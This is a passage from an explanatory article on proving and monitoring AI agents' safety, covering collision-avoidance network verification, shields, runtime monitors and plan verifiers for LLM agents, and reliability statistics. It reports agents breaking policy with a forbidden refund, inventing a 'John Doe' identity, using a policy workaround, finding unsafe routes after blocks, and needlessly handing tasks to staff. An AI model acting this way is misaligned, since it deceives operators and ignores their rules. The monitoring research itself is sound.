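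This search found dangerous encounters within a minute. When Bak and Tran replayed these encounters without rounding, the original networks failed too. In one, the aircraft was moving away from the intruder's path until the system turned it back. Random testing is much worse at finding such cases. At equal altitude, a batch of 1.5 million simulations found about 17 failures on average. When the aircraft started at different altitudes and converged, most batches of that size found none.

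Bak and Tran did obtain a proof after they restricted the aircraft's own speed to between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second. It covered 3.7 million cases and took about 32 minutes. But the system is meant to work from 100 feet per second upwards, and few unmanned aircraft fly as fast as the proof assumes, which is around the speed of sound. The proof also applies only to the version with rounded inputs, and it checks for near-collisions only once per second. Both the failures and the proof concern prototype networks, not the original table.

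Verifiers now attempt much larger networks than these. The largest in the 2026 competition, an image classifier called VGGNet16, has 138 million parameters. The tools may not be able to settle every question about it, and questions about image classifiers are usually narrow, such as whether small changes to one picture can change its label. Large language models have billions of parameters, but the networks in the competition's vision-transformer benchmark, which share the same basic design, all have fewer than 80,000.

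### The proposal for guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues want to extend this kind of assurance to much more capable AI systems. Their proposal, guaranteed safe AI, uses a world model, a specification and a verifier. In Bak and Tran's analysis, the equations of motion are the world model, the 500-foot limit is the specification, and the backward search is the verifier. For an AI system that manages a power grid, the world model would have to predict how the grid responds to each command, and the specification would have to define which blackouts are unacceptable.

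The guarantee can be a limit on the probability of harm, and the world model can include uncertainty. The AI system's internal workings can remain opaque if the verifier checks the actions the system proposes. Dalrymple and colleagues also expect AI to help people build the world models and find the proofs.

The proposal remains a research programme. Its parts exist for narrow systems such as the satellite and the collision-avoidance networks, but the evidence for general-purpose agents is discouraging. Dantas and colleagues found no approach to LLM agents that does everything such a guarantee would need: never approve an unsafe plan (soundness), settle every case (completeness), cope with large problems, preserve the meaning of the requirements and leave the agent useful.

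### Can anyone model an open world?

Verification researchers have raised some of the strongest doubts about world models. Dennis and colleagues argue that nobody can exhaustively verify an autonomous system together with its real environment. A simple model may be far from reality, while a detailed one quickly becomes too complex to analyse. In 2026, *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* still lists unpredictable physical environments and components with hidden workings among the main challenges.

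One reply is that a world model can be useful without being accurate, as long as it allows everything that can really happen, even if it also allows things that can't. The cruise-control proof, for example, even covers reports that the driver is braking and accelerating at the same time. But a very permissive model supports only modest conclusions. To prove that the search robot finds a trapped person, Dennis and colleagues had to assume that its sensors and motors work and that the person stays still.

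An unrealistic model can also be informative when a proof fails. Bak and Tran assumed conditions easier than those of real flight, so the failures they found are strong evidence against the prototype. A successful proof under the same assumptions would have been much weaker evidence in its favour.

The difficulty of proving an agent's behaviour also depends on the setting. An agent that handles refunds acts mostly on a database. Engineers can model exactly what a refund command does to the database because people wrote the database's rules, but they cannot model whether a customer who reports a broken vase is telling the truth. A sensible aim is to prove what the agent does within the software and state the customer's honesty as an assumption.

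### Undecidability

It is also mathematically impossible to build a checker that correctly determines, for every program, whether it will ever perform a forbidden action. If such a checker existed, somebody could write an agent that runs the checker on the agent's own code, performs the forbidden action if the answer is "never", and otherwise stops. Either answer would be wrong, so the checker cannot exist. This argument is a version of Alan Turing's 1936 proof about whether programs halt.

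This rules out a checker that works for every program, but not proofs about particular programs. Engineers can choose designs for which a checker always finishes, such as the six-state robot. A checker can also always finish on a ReLU network, because it has a finite number of cases to check. Katz and colleagues prove that this problem is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every instance quickly, though any instance can be solved given enough time. A checker may also answer "unknown", in which case a cautious operator can refuse to deploy the agent.

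Undecidability matters more when software interacts with continuous motion. Dennis and colleagues note that model checking is decidable for only limited classes of such systems. Bak and Tran's rounding is one way around this. They prove that as the rounding is made ever finer, their method eventually either verifies the rounded system or finds a failure in the original.

The limit also matters for an LLM agent that can write and run any code, since it may then behave like any program. Its developers could restrict its tools, or check each finite plan before the agent carries it out.

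### Scale, restricted designs and AI assistance

In practice, scale is a bigger obstacle than undecidability, because a proof that is possible in principle is useless if it would take too long to complete.

The most practical response is to restrict the design so that a small, verifiable component makes the dangerous decisions. Engineers can also verify some parts of a system and use other evidence for the rest. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* describes an underwater vehicle that follows pipes and cables. Its engineers have verified the networks that interpret its sonar images and some of the whole vehicle's behaviour. They also use simulation and runtime monitoring.

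Restriction has drawbacks, such as the missing delay procedures in the convoy and the very high minimum speed in the ACAS Xu proof. It works best when the agent can still do its job, as it easily can with a limit on refund amounts. A collision-avoidance system that works only near the speed of sound cannot do its job.

AI assistance could reduce the human labour. Two Stony Brook University researchers and Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, built the verification tool vibecheck in two months, mostly with the model Opus 4.8. It came second of thirteen in the 2026 neural-network verification competition, ahead of several tools built on years of research. This is good evidence that AI can build competitive verifiers, but much weaker evidence that verification will soon be feasible for large language models, because the number of cases can still grow exponentially with the size of the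 network.

An AI-written verifier may also contain mistakes. The competition discourages them by deducting 150 points for a wrong answer and awarding only 10 for a correct one, but a deployed aircraft needs stronger protection. It is safer for the verifier to produce a proof that a small, separate program can check step by step. People then need to trust only that program, not the verifier. Katz and colleagues proposed such proofs as future work in 2017.

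Making proofs easier to produce would help most with agents that act mainly on other software and agents that engineers have deliberately limited to a narrow task. It would not correct a wrong world model or a badly chosen specification.

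## Blocking unsafe actions while the agent runs

Engineers who cannot prove in advance that an agent will behave safely can still check each action just before the agent takes it. The simplest runtime monitor blocks any action that would immediately break a rule. This can be too late, because an action that breaks no rule itself may leave the agent unable to avoid breaking one later. A shield is a runtime monitor that permits only actions after which the agent can still stay safe.

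### Calculating a shield

Suppose a delivery vehicle is heading for a wall. Once a second it chooses to accelerate at 5 m/s², hold its speed, or brake at 5 m/s², and its top speed is 15 m/s. At 10 m/s it needs 10²/(2 × 5) = 10 metres to stop. If it is 12 metres from the wall, it can hold its speed for another second without hitting the wall, so a monitor that checks only the next second would allow it to do so. The vehicle would then be 2 metres from the wall, still moving at 10 m/s, and could not stop in time.

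A shield avoids this by working from the set of states in which the agent can stay safe forever if it acts correctly. Researchers call this set the winning region. Here, a state consists of a speed and a distance to the wall. The calculation starts with the set *W*₀ of all states in which the vehicle has not hit the wall, and then removes states in rounds:

*W*ₖ₊₁ = the states in *W*ₖ where at least one action keeps every possible next state inside *W*ₖ

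When a round removes nothing, the remaining set is the winning region. The table gives the shortest distance to the wall, in metres, remaining in the set after each round.

| Speed | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 m/s | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 m/s | 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 10 m/s | 0 | 7.5 | 10 | 10 |
| 15 m/s | 0 | 12.5 | 20 | 22.5 |

Braking is always the safest action here. From 10 m/s, one second of braking covers 7.5 metres, so round 1 removes all shorter distances. The vehicle is then still moving at 5 m/s and needs another 2.5 metres to stop, so round 2 raises the limit to 10 metres. A fourth round changes nothing, and the final limits match the stopping-distance formula.

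The shield permits an action only if it leads to a state in the winning region. For a vehicle travelling at 10 m/s, this gives the following limits.

| Action for the next second | Distance covered | Speed afterwards | Distance then needed | Distance needed now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerate | 12.5 m | 15 m/s | 22.5 m | 35 m |
| Hold speed | 10 m | 10 m/s | 10 m | 20 m |
| Brake | 7.5 m | 5 m/s | 2.5 m | 10 m |

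At 40 metres from the wall, the shield permits all three actions. At 30 metres it forbids accelerating, and at 15 metres it permits only braking. (A vehicle with finer control could brake more gently at 15 metres, but at no less than about 2.2 m/s².) No action is safe closer than 10 metres, so the shield must be running before the vehicle gets there.

The calculation refers to "every possible next state" because other road users, unlike a wall, can move. *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2021) treats the problem as a game between the agent and its environment. A state belongs to the winning region only if the agent has a strategy from that state that keeps it safe whatever the environment does.

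The engineer's model determines which moves count as possible. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) counts any situation that the model rules out as a win for the agent, so the shield's guarantee doesn't cover those situations. If ice halves the vehicle's braking to 2.5 m/s², the vehicle needs 20 metres to stop from 10 m/s. The shield, which is built for normal braking, still lets the vehicle hold its speed when it is 20 metres from an obstacle, so it crashes.

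The 2017 paper requires a shield to be correct and to interfere as little as possible. Engineers can place it before the agent, where it supplies a list of permitted actions, or after the agent, where it replaces unsafe choices. The paper's agents learn by trial and error, which is dangerous when an error can destroy the machine. *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (2024) notes that a shield keeps such an agent safe both during and after learning.

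Sometimes no action is completely safe. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) therefore replaces the absolute guarantee with a limit on the probability of harm, such as 1%. The agent has a "safety level", roughly the risk it may still take, and the shield permits only choices that keep the total risk within the limit. This method requires reliable probabilities for each action's outcomes.

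### Rule-based monitors for LLM agents

A shield needs a model of how each action changes the world. Engineers can write such a model for a vehicle on a straight road, but nobody can list every possible state of a conversation with a customer. Monitors for LLM agents therefore mostly check the next tool call against written rules.

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) introduced a small language for writing rules that a monitor enforces while the agent runs. Each rule has a trigger, a set of conditions to check, and a response. For example, one rule is triggered when the agent is about to transfer money. If the recipient is not a family member, the monitor pauses the transfer and asks the user to confirm it. Other responses are to stop the agent, carry out a fixed action instead, or have the language model reconsider.

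AgentSpec was tested on three kinds of agent. The first was a simulated household robot, which received dangerous instructions such as pouring water onto a laptop. Without AgentSpec, the robot carried out up to 79% of the instructions in a hazard category. With AgentSpec, it carried out none in any of the ten categories, and its success rate on harmless tasks fell only from 58.6% to 54.3%. The rule about pouring lists things that may get wet, such as houseplants, and stops the robot from pouring on anything else.

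For driving software, the rules prevented violations in every run of eight scenarios in which the car had previously broken a traffic law or failed to finish its journey. For an agent that writes and runs code, Wang and colleagues report that the rules caught over 90% of risky programs. The agent tried to run code for 422 of 750 risky instructions, and the rules flagged 333 of these attempts, or 79%. The share rises to 91% when two categories are excluded in which the agent's code did not contain the flaw it had been asked to include. The researchers judged 58 of the flagged programs harmless.

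These results show that the language can express useful rules, but not that the rules would catch unforeseen dangers, because Wang and colleagues wrote them from the test set's descriptions of the risks. In a fairer test, OpenAI's o1, a model from 2024, wrote the rules after seeing a tenth of the code and robot cases and none of the driving cases. Its rules caught 87% of the risky code and 71% of the robot's hazards in the remaining cases, and prevented violations in five of the eight driving scenarios. Newer models would probably write better rules, but the gap between o1's 71% and the hand-written rules' 100% gives some idea of how much it helped to know the test's risks in advance.

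### Steering the model's output

Many rules for customer-service agents concern the order of actions. For example, an agent must identify the customer before opening an order. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces Agent-C, which enforces such rules. Its rule for opening an order requires that an earlier identity lookup succeeded and returned the order's owner.

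Agent-C intervenes while the language model is still writing the tool call. It reads the partly written call, fetches any facts it needs from the database, and adds the call to the trace so far. It then checks whether the trace can still satisfy the rules, using a solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions can all be true together. If the trace can't satisfy the rules, Agent-C goes back and makes the model choose different tokens (the small pieces of text that a model produces one at a time). This technique is called constrained generation.

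Companies that sell access to their models usually don't reveal all the token probabilities. For these models, Agent-C waits for the complete call and requests another if the call breaks a rule. Whether or not the probabilities are available, Agent-C stops after a fixed number of attempts and issues an error that doesn't change the database, instead of running the unsafe call.

Agent-C accepts a call if at least one continuation of the trace would satisfy the rules. This condition is weaker than a shield's, which requires that the agent can stay safe whatever the environment does. For example, if a rule requires the agent to close every file it opens, Agent-C lets the agent open a file because it could close the file later, but nothing ensures that it will. The guarantee for complete runs therefore covers only runs that end normally, not those that end in an error. Kamath and colleagues also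 assume that no other program changes the database between the check and the action, and a busy shop would have to ensure this itself.

The τ-bench benchmark tests agents that serve simulated customers of a shop and an airline under written rules. On this benchmark, Agent-C raised conformance, the measure of rule-following, from 77.4% to 100% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 83.7% to 100% for GPT-5. The safe success rate, which is the share of tasks completed correctly without breaking a rule, rose from 71.8% to 75.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 66.1% to 70.6% for GPT-5.

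One simulated customer had paid by credit card and demanded a refund to a PayPal account. Sonnet 4.5 tried to make the refund although its instructions forbade it. With Agent-C, the agent refused and passed the customer to a staff member.

Weaker models gained more. Models with downloadable weights averaged 38% conformance without a monitor, 82% with AgentSpec and 100% with Agent-C. On the shop's tasks, Agent-C raised the safe success rate of one of these models, Qwen3-32B, from 26% to 53%, while DynaGuard, which uses a second language model as the judge, lowered it to 10%.

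### The verifier tax

A monitor can make an agent safe but useless. *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) reports an apparently severe case: its checker intercepted up to 94% of forbidden actions, but the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks safely in most settings. The details support a much narrower conclusion, although the review by Dantas and colleagues calls this the most significant experimental finding about enforcement.

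Sah and colleagues tested three designs with two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, on 50 airline tasks and 115 retail tasks from τ-bench. They ran each task three times per model and design, for 2,970 runs in total. In the first design, the model's tool calls ran immediately. In the second, the same model also acted as a planner and as a checker that applied general principles. The third design added the airline's or shop's rules to the checker's instructions. Each cell below gives the percentage of tasks completed, followed by the safe success rate.

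| Model and setting | No checker | General checker | Checker with rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7 / 0.0 | 25.3 / 0.7 | 23.3 / 0.0 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2 / 0.0 | 20.0 / 0.0 | 21.5 / 0.6 |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7 / 0.7 | 26.0 / 5.3 | 25.3 / 4.7 |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9 / 2.6 | 5.5 / 4.4 | 5.5 / 2.9 |

Safe success was below 5% in eleven of the twelve settings, but checking didn't cause this, because the rate was just as low without a checker. Checking slightly improved the rate for GLM-4-9B and had little effect on how many tasks the agents completed. The clearest drawback was the extra computation, since designs with a checker processed 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens as those without one.

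The section that calculates the 94% figure defines it as the probability that the checker intercepts a forbidden tool call, and gives 94.1% for GPT-OSS-20B on retail tasks. The figure therefore counts actions, although the paper's introduction and conclusion describe it as a share of episodes, meaning complete runs. An agent that proposes a forbidden action three times and has it rejected each time adds three interceptions to the total.

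In most of the recorded violations, the agent invented an identity. In one retail run, a customer was reluctant to give personal details, so the agent looked up "John Doe" with the postcode 12345. The lookup succeeded and the agent completed the task. A separate audit program found invented identifiers in 93.7% of GPT-OSS-20B's retail runs.

The checker was unlikely to stop these calls because it was instructed to approve every tool that searches for a customer. The 94% figure probably leaves out most of them, since it is otherwise hard to reconcile with the audit. Dantas and colleagues attribute the low safe success to agents finding other unsafe routes after the checker blocked them. But in the John Doe run, the agent had no checker to evade.

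The study also does not test strict blocking. The checker was itself a language model, and after three consecutive rejections the system carried out the agent's last proposal anyway. This happened in only 28 runs. When Sah and colleagues recalculated the results as if those runs had stopped, overall success changed in only one setting, by one run. The checker's judgement was a bigger weakness than this override.

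These agents often failed even without a rejection, and a rejection on its own was only slightly associated with failure. Runs in which the checker rejected something but no tool returned an error succeeded 18.7% of the time, compared with 21.3% for runs with neither problem. Runs with both a rejection and a tool error succeeded 7.7% of the time.

Sah and colleagues recommend replacing the checker's judgement with a program that rejects any identifier the agent did not obtain from an earlier step. This is sensible, and such a program would have rejected "John Doe". Dantas and colleagues warn that the finding rests on one study and needs replication.

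### Feedback from checks written as code

Bhat, Ekbote and colleagues (2026) provide evidence in *interwhen* that checking an agent's steps can help it finish its work. They had Claude Opus 4.7 turn written policies into code that runs these checks. When a check fails, the agent receives an explanation and tries again. After five failed corrections the system gives no answer, so it never lets a rejected action through.

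On telecom support tasks, checks based on the written policy raised Qwen3-30B's success from 32% to 42%. Adding rules that the researchers inferred from failed runs brought it to 71%. Adding a small language model that read each request and listed the tool calls needed to complete it raised it to 88%, though this last addition is closer to helping with the task than to enforcing safety.

Some of the missing rules were very specific. The policy let the agent add up to 2 GB of data to a customer's plan, but the benchmark required exactly 2 GB. Vague policies caused the opposite problem. One policy warned against calling tools before getting the necessary information, and the resulting checks sometimes blocked acceptable calls.

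### Verifying the plan as well

A monitor that checks one call at a time may detect a problem only after the agent has taken steps it cannot undo. To address this, *SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) has the agent write a plan and verifies it before any tool runs. The plan is a small program that states which tools to call, in which order and under which conditions.

Their example is a request to cancel an airline reservation. Two of the airline's rules are that the agent must first check that the passenger has not already flown any part of the trip, and that a passenger may cancel within 24 hours of booking. The agent proposes this plan:

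1. Look up the reservation.
2. Calculate how many hours have passed since the booking.
3. If the answer is 24 or less, cancel the reservation. Otherwise, decline.

The plan reads well, but it never checks whether the passenger has flown. In Soteria, the first rule takes roughly this form, where ∀ means "for every" and ∃ means "there is":

∀ cancellation *c*, ∃ flown-status check *d*: *d* comes before *c*, concerns the same reservation, and confirms that no flight has been flown

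The verifier follows every path through the plan and logs the calls on each. It considers both outcomes of step 3, so it can check the plan without the age of the booking. On the path where the answer is 24 or less, the log contains a cancellation but no flown-status check, which breaks the rule. Soteria rejects the plan and reports the broken rule to the agent. The agent can then add the check, but the verifier will reject the new plan too unless it also declines if the passenger has flown.

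The verifier also confirms that each tool receives valid inputs and that the plan cannot get stuck. For example, a plan with one branch for "24 or less" and another for "more than 24" has a next step for every possible answer. To keep plans short, Soteria provides verified sub-plans for standard procedures such as refunds. In one test, 65 of 68 plans passed within the allowed attempts with these sub-plans, and 38 of 60 passed without them.

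The language model may depart from a verified plan when carrying it out, and if verification fails after eight retries, Soteria proceeds with the best partly verified plan. A runtime monitor therefore compares every proposed call with the rules and the trace so far. If the agent tries to cancel without the flown-status check, the monitor blocks the call and reports the missing check. The agent also sees the remaining steps of its plan, so it can continue.

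The monitor accounts for most of the improvement in conformance. On the airline tasks, agents with verified plans but no monitor followed every rule in 80% of runs with GPT-5.4-mini and in 56% to 58% with Gemini 3 Flash. With the monitor, both reached 100%. A monitor can only block actions, so the plan is also needed to include actions that must happen later. Under one rule, the agent must read a file back after writing it, and the verifier can reject any plan with a path that omits this step.

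He and colleagues tested Soteria on 207 tasks: 50 for an airline, 114 for a shop, and 43 longer jobs with files and documents. They used four models and compared Soteria with AgentSpec, two other monitoring systems and an agent without a monitor. Soteria had 100% conformance throughout, while no alternative exceeded 93%. Its safe success rate was between 4.7 and 43.9 percentage points higher than that of the best alternative for the same model and benchmark.

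The largest gain was on the shop's tasks with Claude Opus 4.6, where safe success rose from 46.5% to 90.4%. Much of this gain came from reducing the model's excessive caution. Without Soteria, the model often gathered all the information for an exchange and then passed the customer to a member of staff. With Soteria, the plan specified which action to take next.

These results weaken the case that the verifier tax is general. Opus 4.6 safely completed 52% of the airline tasks even without a monitor, so safe completion rates near zero are not typical of stronger models. But the two studies used different models, rules and versions of the benchmark, and they do not isolate the effect of strict blocking.

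Soteria's advantage in completed tasks is also less certain than its conformance. Its conformance was 100% in all five repeated runs on the airline tasks with GPT-5.4-mini and only three planning retries. Its safe success rate in those runs averaged 50.8%, against 48.0% for AgentSpec, and the 95% confidence intervals overlapped. On the airline and retail tasks, Soteria cost 1.7 to 6.7 times as much as the same model without a monitor, because it writes a new plan after each customer message.

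### What full conformance means

Soteria's 100% score measures compliance with 98 formal rules. A language model drafted the rules, and the researchers compared them with the policies clause by clause, which took a few hours per benchmark. They also corrected some rules and added missing ones while examining the results. The monitor enforces the same rules that the experiment uses to count violations, so a score below 100% would have meant a fault in the software. The score doesn't measure whether the rules capture what the airline wants. If a rule mistranslates the policy, the monitor guarantees compliance with the mistranslated rule.

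It can be unclear whether an agent behaved correctly, as one airline run shows. A customer wanted to cancel a reservation, and an agent without a monitor upgraded it to business class, which the policy allows passengers to cancel. He and colleagues call this an unintended workaround. Yet the benchmark gave the run full marks because the final database matched its answer key, so its designers apparently expected the upgrade. Soteria's rule accepts any reservation that an earlier lookup shows to be in business class, so as written it seems to allow the workaround once the agent has looked the reservation up again. The airline must decide whether it objects to the workaround before anyone can say whether the agent behaved correctly.

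The rules also cover only what a monitor can enforce from the trace of tool calls. Within that limit, He and colleagues checked that they had a formula for every rule about database changes. A rule that the agent must be honest about fees would need a monitor that can interpret the conversation.

### Guards that need to perceive

The same difficulty is more serious for machines in the physical world. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, distinguish guards that engineers can verify by conventional means from guards that depend on machine learning. An unmanned aircraft that must stay inside a fixed region of airspace can have the first kind, because an ordinary navigation system can track its position and an ordinary guidance system can take over if the aircraft approaches the boundary.

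A driverless car usually needs the second kind. The rule "leave enough room to stop" is simple, and engineers can prove that the braking shield applies it correctly. But the shield needs the distance to the nearest obstacle, which often comes from a neural network that interprets camera images. If a pedestrian is 8 metres away and the network estimates 25 metres, a shield with the limits calculated above lets a car travelling at 10 m/s hold its speed. If the network misses the pedestrian altogether, the shield has no distance to that pedestrian to check.

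One alternative is a crude guard with simpler sensors and conventional software, such as an emergency brake that stops for any large object ahead. Bloomfield and Rushby consider this easier to verify, but it doesn't cover every danger. They cite a study that sorted 5.9 million accidents into 37 categories, only some of which are forward collisions. Sudden braking is also unpleasant and can itself be dangerous. The main system must also take the guard into account, and may have to reject a safe manoeuvre because it would trigger the brake.

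They favour several layers of protection, as in a nuclear power station. The main system drives, a second learned system monitors for danger and intervenes gently, and the crude brake is the last resort. The second layer doesn't have to be perfect, since its purpose is to make emergency stops rare.

Multiplying the layers' failure rates gives the rate at which they fail together only if their failures are independent. In that case, two systems that each fail once in 10,000 demands would fail together once in 100 million. Bloomfield and Rushby see no practical way to establish independence, and a scene that confuses one vision system may well confuse another.

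Engineers can sometimes change the task so that the monitor has less to perceive. A shuttle bus on an isolated track, for example, doesn't need to recognise cyclists. Similarly, if an online shop's agent needs a customer's consent to issue a refund, the shop could have the customer press a button. The monitor can then check a database entry instead of interpreting chat replies such as "fine, I suppose", which it may get wrong.

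## Estimating the risk that proof does not cover

Proofs and monitors cannot rule out that a driverless car's vision network will miss a pedestrian, or that a language model will misread a complaint. Engineers must estimate how often such failures happen by counting them in tests or in operation. Even a record with no failures, like that of the car that drives a million miles without intervention, supports only an upper limit on the failure rate, because no number of trials can show that the rate is zero.

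### The rule of three

Suppose an agent fails each trial with probability *p*, and the trials are independent. The chance of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so:

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

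If a refund agent handles 300 test claims without a mistake, its error rate could still be as high as 1%. In a shop with 10,000 claims a month, that would mean 100 wrong decisions a month. Mistakes during testing raise this upper limit to about 4.7/*n* after one and 6.3/*n* after two, where *n* is the number of test claims.

### How many miles would demonstrate safety

In 2016 RAND, an American research institute, applied this reasoning to road deaths. Human drivers were involved in 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that they are no worse, driverless cars would need to drive about 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. If one death occurred during the test, the requirement would rise to about 435 million miles.

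The required mileage falls as the human death rate rises. At 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, roughly the US rate in 2024, it is 250 million miles. It also depends on whether one counts deaths or fatal crashes. The website Driverless Future objects that RAND counted deaths, although one crash can kill several people. Using the website's figures of 32,166 fatal crashes and 35,091 deaths, counting crashes raises the requirement from 275 million miles to about 300 million.

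Another correction works in the opposite direction, reducing the miles the fleet needs to match the human figure. If two cars each travel 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed after 100. A company counts every crash that involves one of its cars, so the fair human figure is the number of *vehicles* in fatal crashes per mile, which is higher than the number of crashes per mile.

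### Waymo's crash record

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. It considers this too few miles for a statistically significant comparison of deaths, so it compares outcomes that happen more often.

Waymo's benchmark is the rate at which human-driven passenger vehicles crash in the same areas, calculated from police reports and official mileage estimates. It excludes freeways and gives more weight to the districts where Waymo's cars drive most. Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault, and counts injuries to anyone involved.

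| Outcome | Crashes expected at the human rate | Waymo's crashes | Reduction | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79% to 85% |

The crash counts are calculated from Waymo's published percentages and differences. The intervals use the exact Poisson method, a standard calculation for rare events, and treat the human rate as known. This simplification is reasonable because Waymo shows that extra human data barely changes the result once the benchmark covers more than 100 million miles. The interval for serious injuries is the widest because it rests on only three crashes.

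The reductions vary by type of crash. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with 404 expected at the human rate, and 7 with pedestrians, compared with 93. The reduction was smallest for rear-end collisions, with 88 compared with 169. This may be partly because a driver can do less to avoid being hit from behind.

Waymo did this analysis itself, but it has published the method in peer-reviewed papers and releases the data so that others can repeat the calculation. Independent criticism has been fairly general. Quartz (2026) reports that analysts have reservations because the cars use only pre-mapped urban roads. *Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem* (Hawkins, 2026) notes that some safety advocates call the data incomplete.

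Waymo lists more specific limitations. People don't report every crash to the police, so Waymo raises the human injury rate on the assumption that 32% of injury crashes go unreported. Without this correction, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%. Waymo does not make this correction for crashes that cause serious injuries or deploy airbags, which probably makes human drivers look slightly safer than they are. It also does not adjust for the time of day, although crash rates are higher late at night.

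The benchmark also includes drunk and distracted drivers and people in old cars. In a study with the reinsurer Swiss Re covering 25 million miles, Waymo's injury claims were 92% below those of all human drivers and 90% below those of people in recent models. Nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive, so Waymo cannot calculate a comparable crash rate for them.

These objections are too small to explain a reduction of 80% or more on the streets where Waymo operates. But the result is weak evidence about how the cars perform on freeways or in snow, and a low crash rate doesn't establish that they obey every traffic law. Bloomberg Law's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025) describes a recall after the cars repeatedly failed to stop for school buses.

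### Why average success misleads

Developers of LLM agents usually report the average success rate over a set of tasks. An agent that succeeds on 90% of independent attempts will succeed eight times in a row only 43% of the time (0.9⁸). This calculation assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success, but real tasks differ in difficulty.

Suppose two refund agents both handle 90% of claims correctly on average. The first has a 10% chance of mishandling any claim, while the second always handles nine types of claim correctly and always fails on a tenth, equally common type. If each agent handles every claim eight times, the first gets all eight right for 43% of claims and the second for 90%. The second agent is also easier to make safe, because a shop can send the tenth type of claim to a person.

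To tell such agents apart, researchers repeat each task. If an agent passes *c* of *n* runs, they estimate the chance that *k* new runs would all succeed as C(*c*, *k*)/C(*n*, *k*), where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* runs from *n*. They average this over all tasks and call the result pass^*k*. *Bank-World* (2026), a test of agents on banking tasks, notes that pass^*k* can be read this way only if the repeated runs of each task are independent and the agent's set-up stays fixed.

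*One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) reports results for 507 business tasks, each run 20 times. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.5% of runs. If its chance of success had been the same on every task, it would have passed all 20 runs on about 0.03% of tasks. Instead, it passed all 20 on 47.5% of tasks and failed all 20 on another 21%. The tasks it always failed account for about 62% of its failures. Kimi-K3, by contrast, completed 94% of the tasks at least once but only 18% every time.

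Models are inconsistent even on elementary questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) uses groups of four closely related questions and tests whether models answer all four correctly four times each. The five best models were correct on 96% to 98% of individual attempts, but on average they got all 16 attempts right for only 86% of groups. The exam includes only questions that at least one model failed during development, so the results exaggerate how often models fail on easy questions in general. People answered 91% of the original questions correctly on a single attempt.

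### Consistency, robustness and predictability

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measured more than repeated success. They tested 15 models released between early 2024 and May 2026 on 165 general-assistant tasks from a benchmark called GAIA and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench, with five runs of each task. (They left out the other 24 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in them.)

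Their score for consistent outcomes is (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of a task's runs that succeed. It is 1 if every run has the same result, 0.36 if four of five succeed, and 0 if half do. Consistency was modest even for the newest models. Agents tended to choose similar types of action in each run but in a different order, which makes their work harder to audit.

To measure robustness, Rabanser and colleagues made tools fail, changed data formats and reworded requests. Most models handled faulty tools and new formats well, but several did noticeably worse on GAIA when the same request had typos or casual phrasing.

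In the test of predictability, each agent rated its confidence after finishing a task. Newer models' average confidence was closer to their real success rate. On the airline tasks, however, most models' ratings were no better than chance at separating successes from failures, and only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better. Such ratings would therefore be little help to a clerk deciding which refunds to check.

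Rabanser and colleagues conclude that two years of rapid gains in capability brought only small gains in reliability. That conclusion depends partly on their consistency score, which gives an agent that always fails a task as much credit as one that always succeeds. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, the share of tasks with the same result in all 20 runs rose only from 58% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 68% for Opus 5. But the share that succeeded in all 20 runs, which matters more to a customer, tripled from 16% to 48%.

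### When the software changes

A risk estimate applies to the software version that produced the data. Waymo combines crashes from all its versions because each has too few to be informative alone, so a bad update would barely change the combined crash rate. If Waymo's cars became as dangerous as average human drivers for the next 10 million miles, the overall reduction in injury crashes would fall only from 82% to 79%. A chart of crashes by software version would show the problem much sooner, as a jump from about 7 injury crashes per 10 million miles to about 38.

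Subtracting successive totals gives a rough estimate of how safe recent versions are. Waymo's figures up to March 2026 imply about 3 serious crashes, compared with 50 expected at the human rate, and its figures up to June imply about 3, compared with 58. The 51 million miles driven between those dates seem to have added no serious crashes, while human drivers would have had about eight. By the rule of three, that quarter alone supports a reduction of at least about 60%, unless late police reports add a crash.

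Developers of LLM agents can learn more quickly because they can rerun the same tasks after every update. Rabanser and colleagues recommend automating these reruns and checking consistency and robustness as well as accuracy.

### When conditions differ from the test

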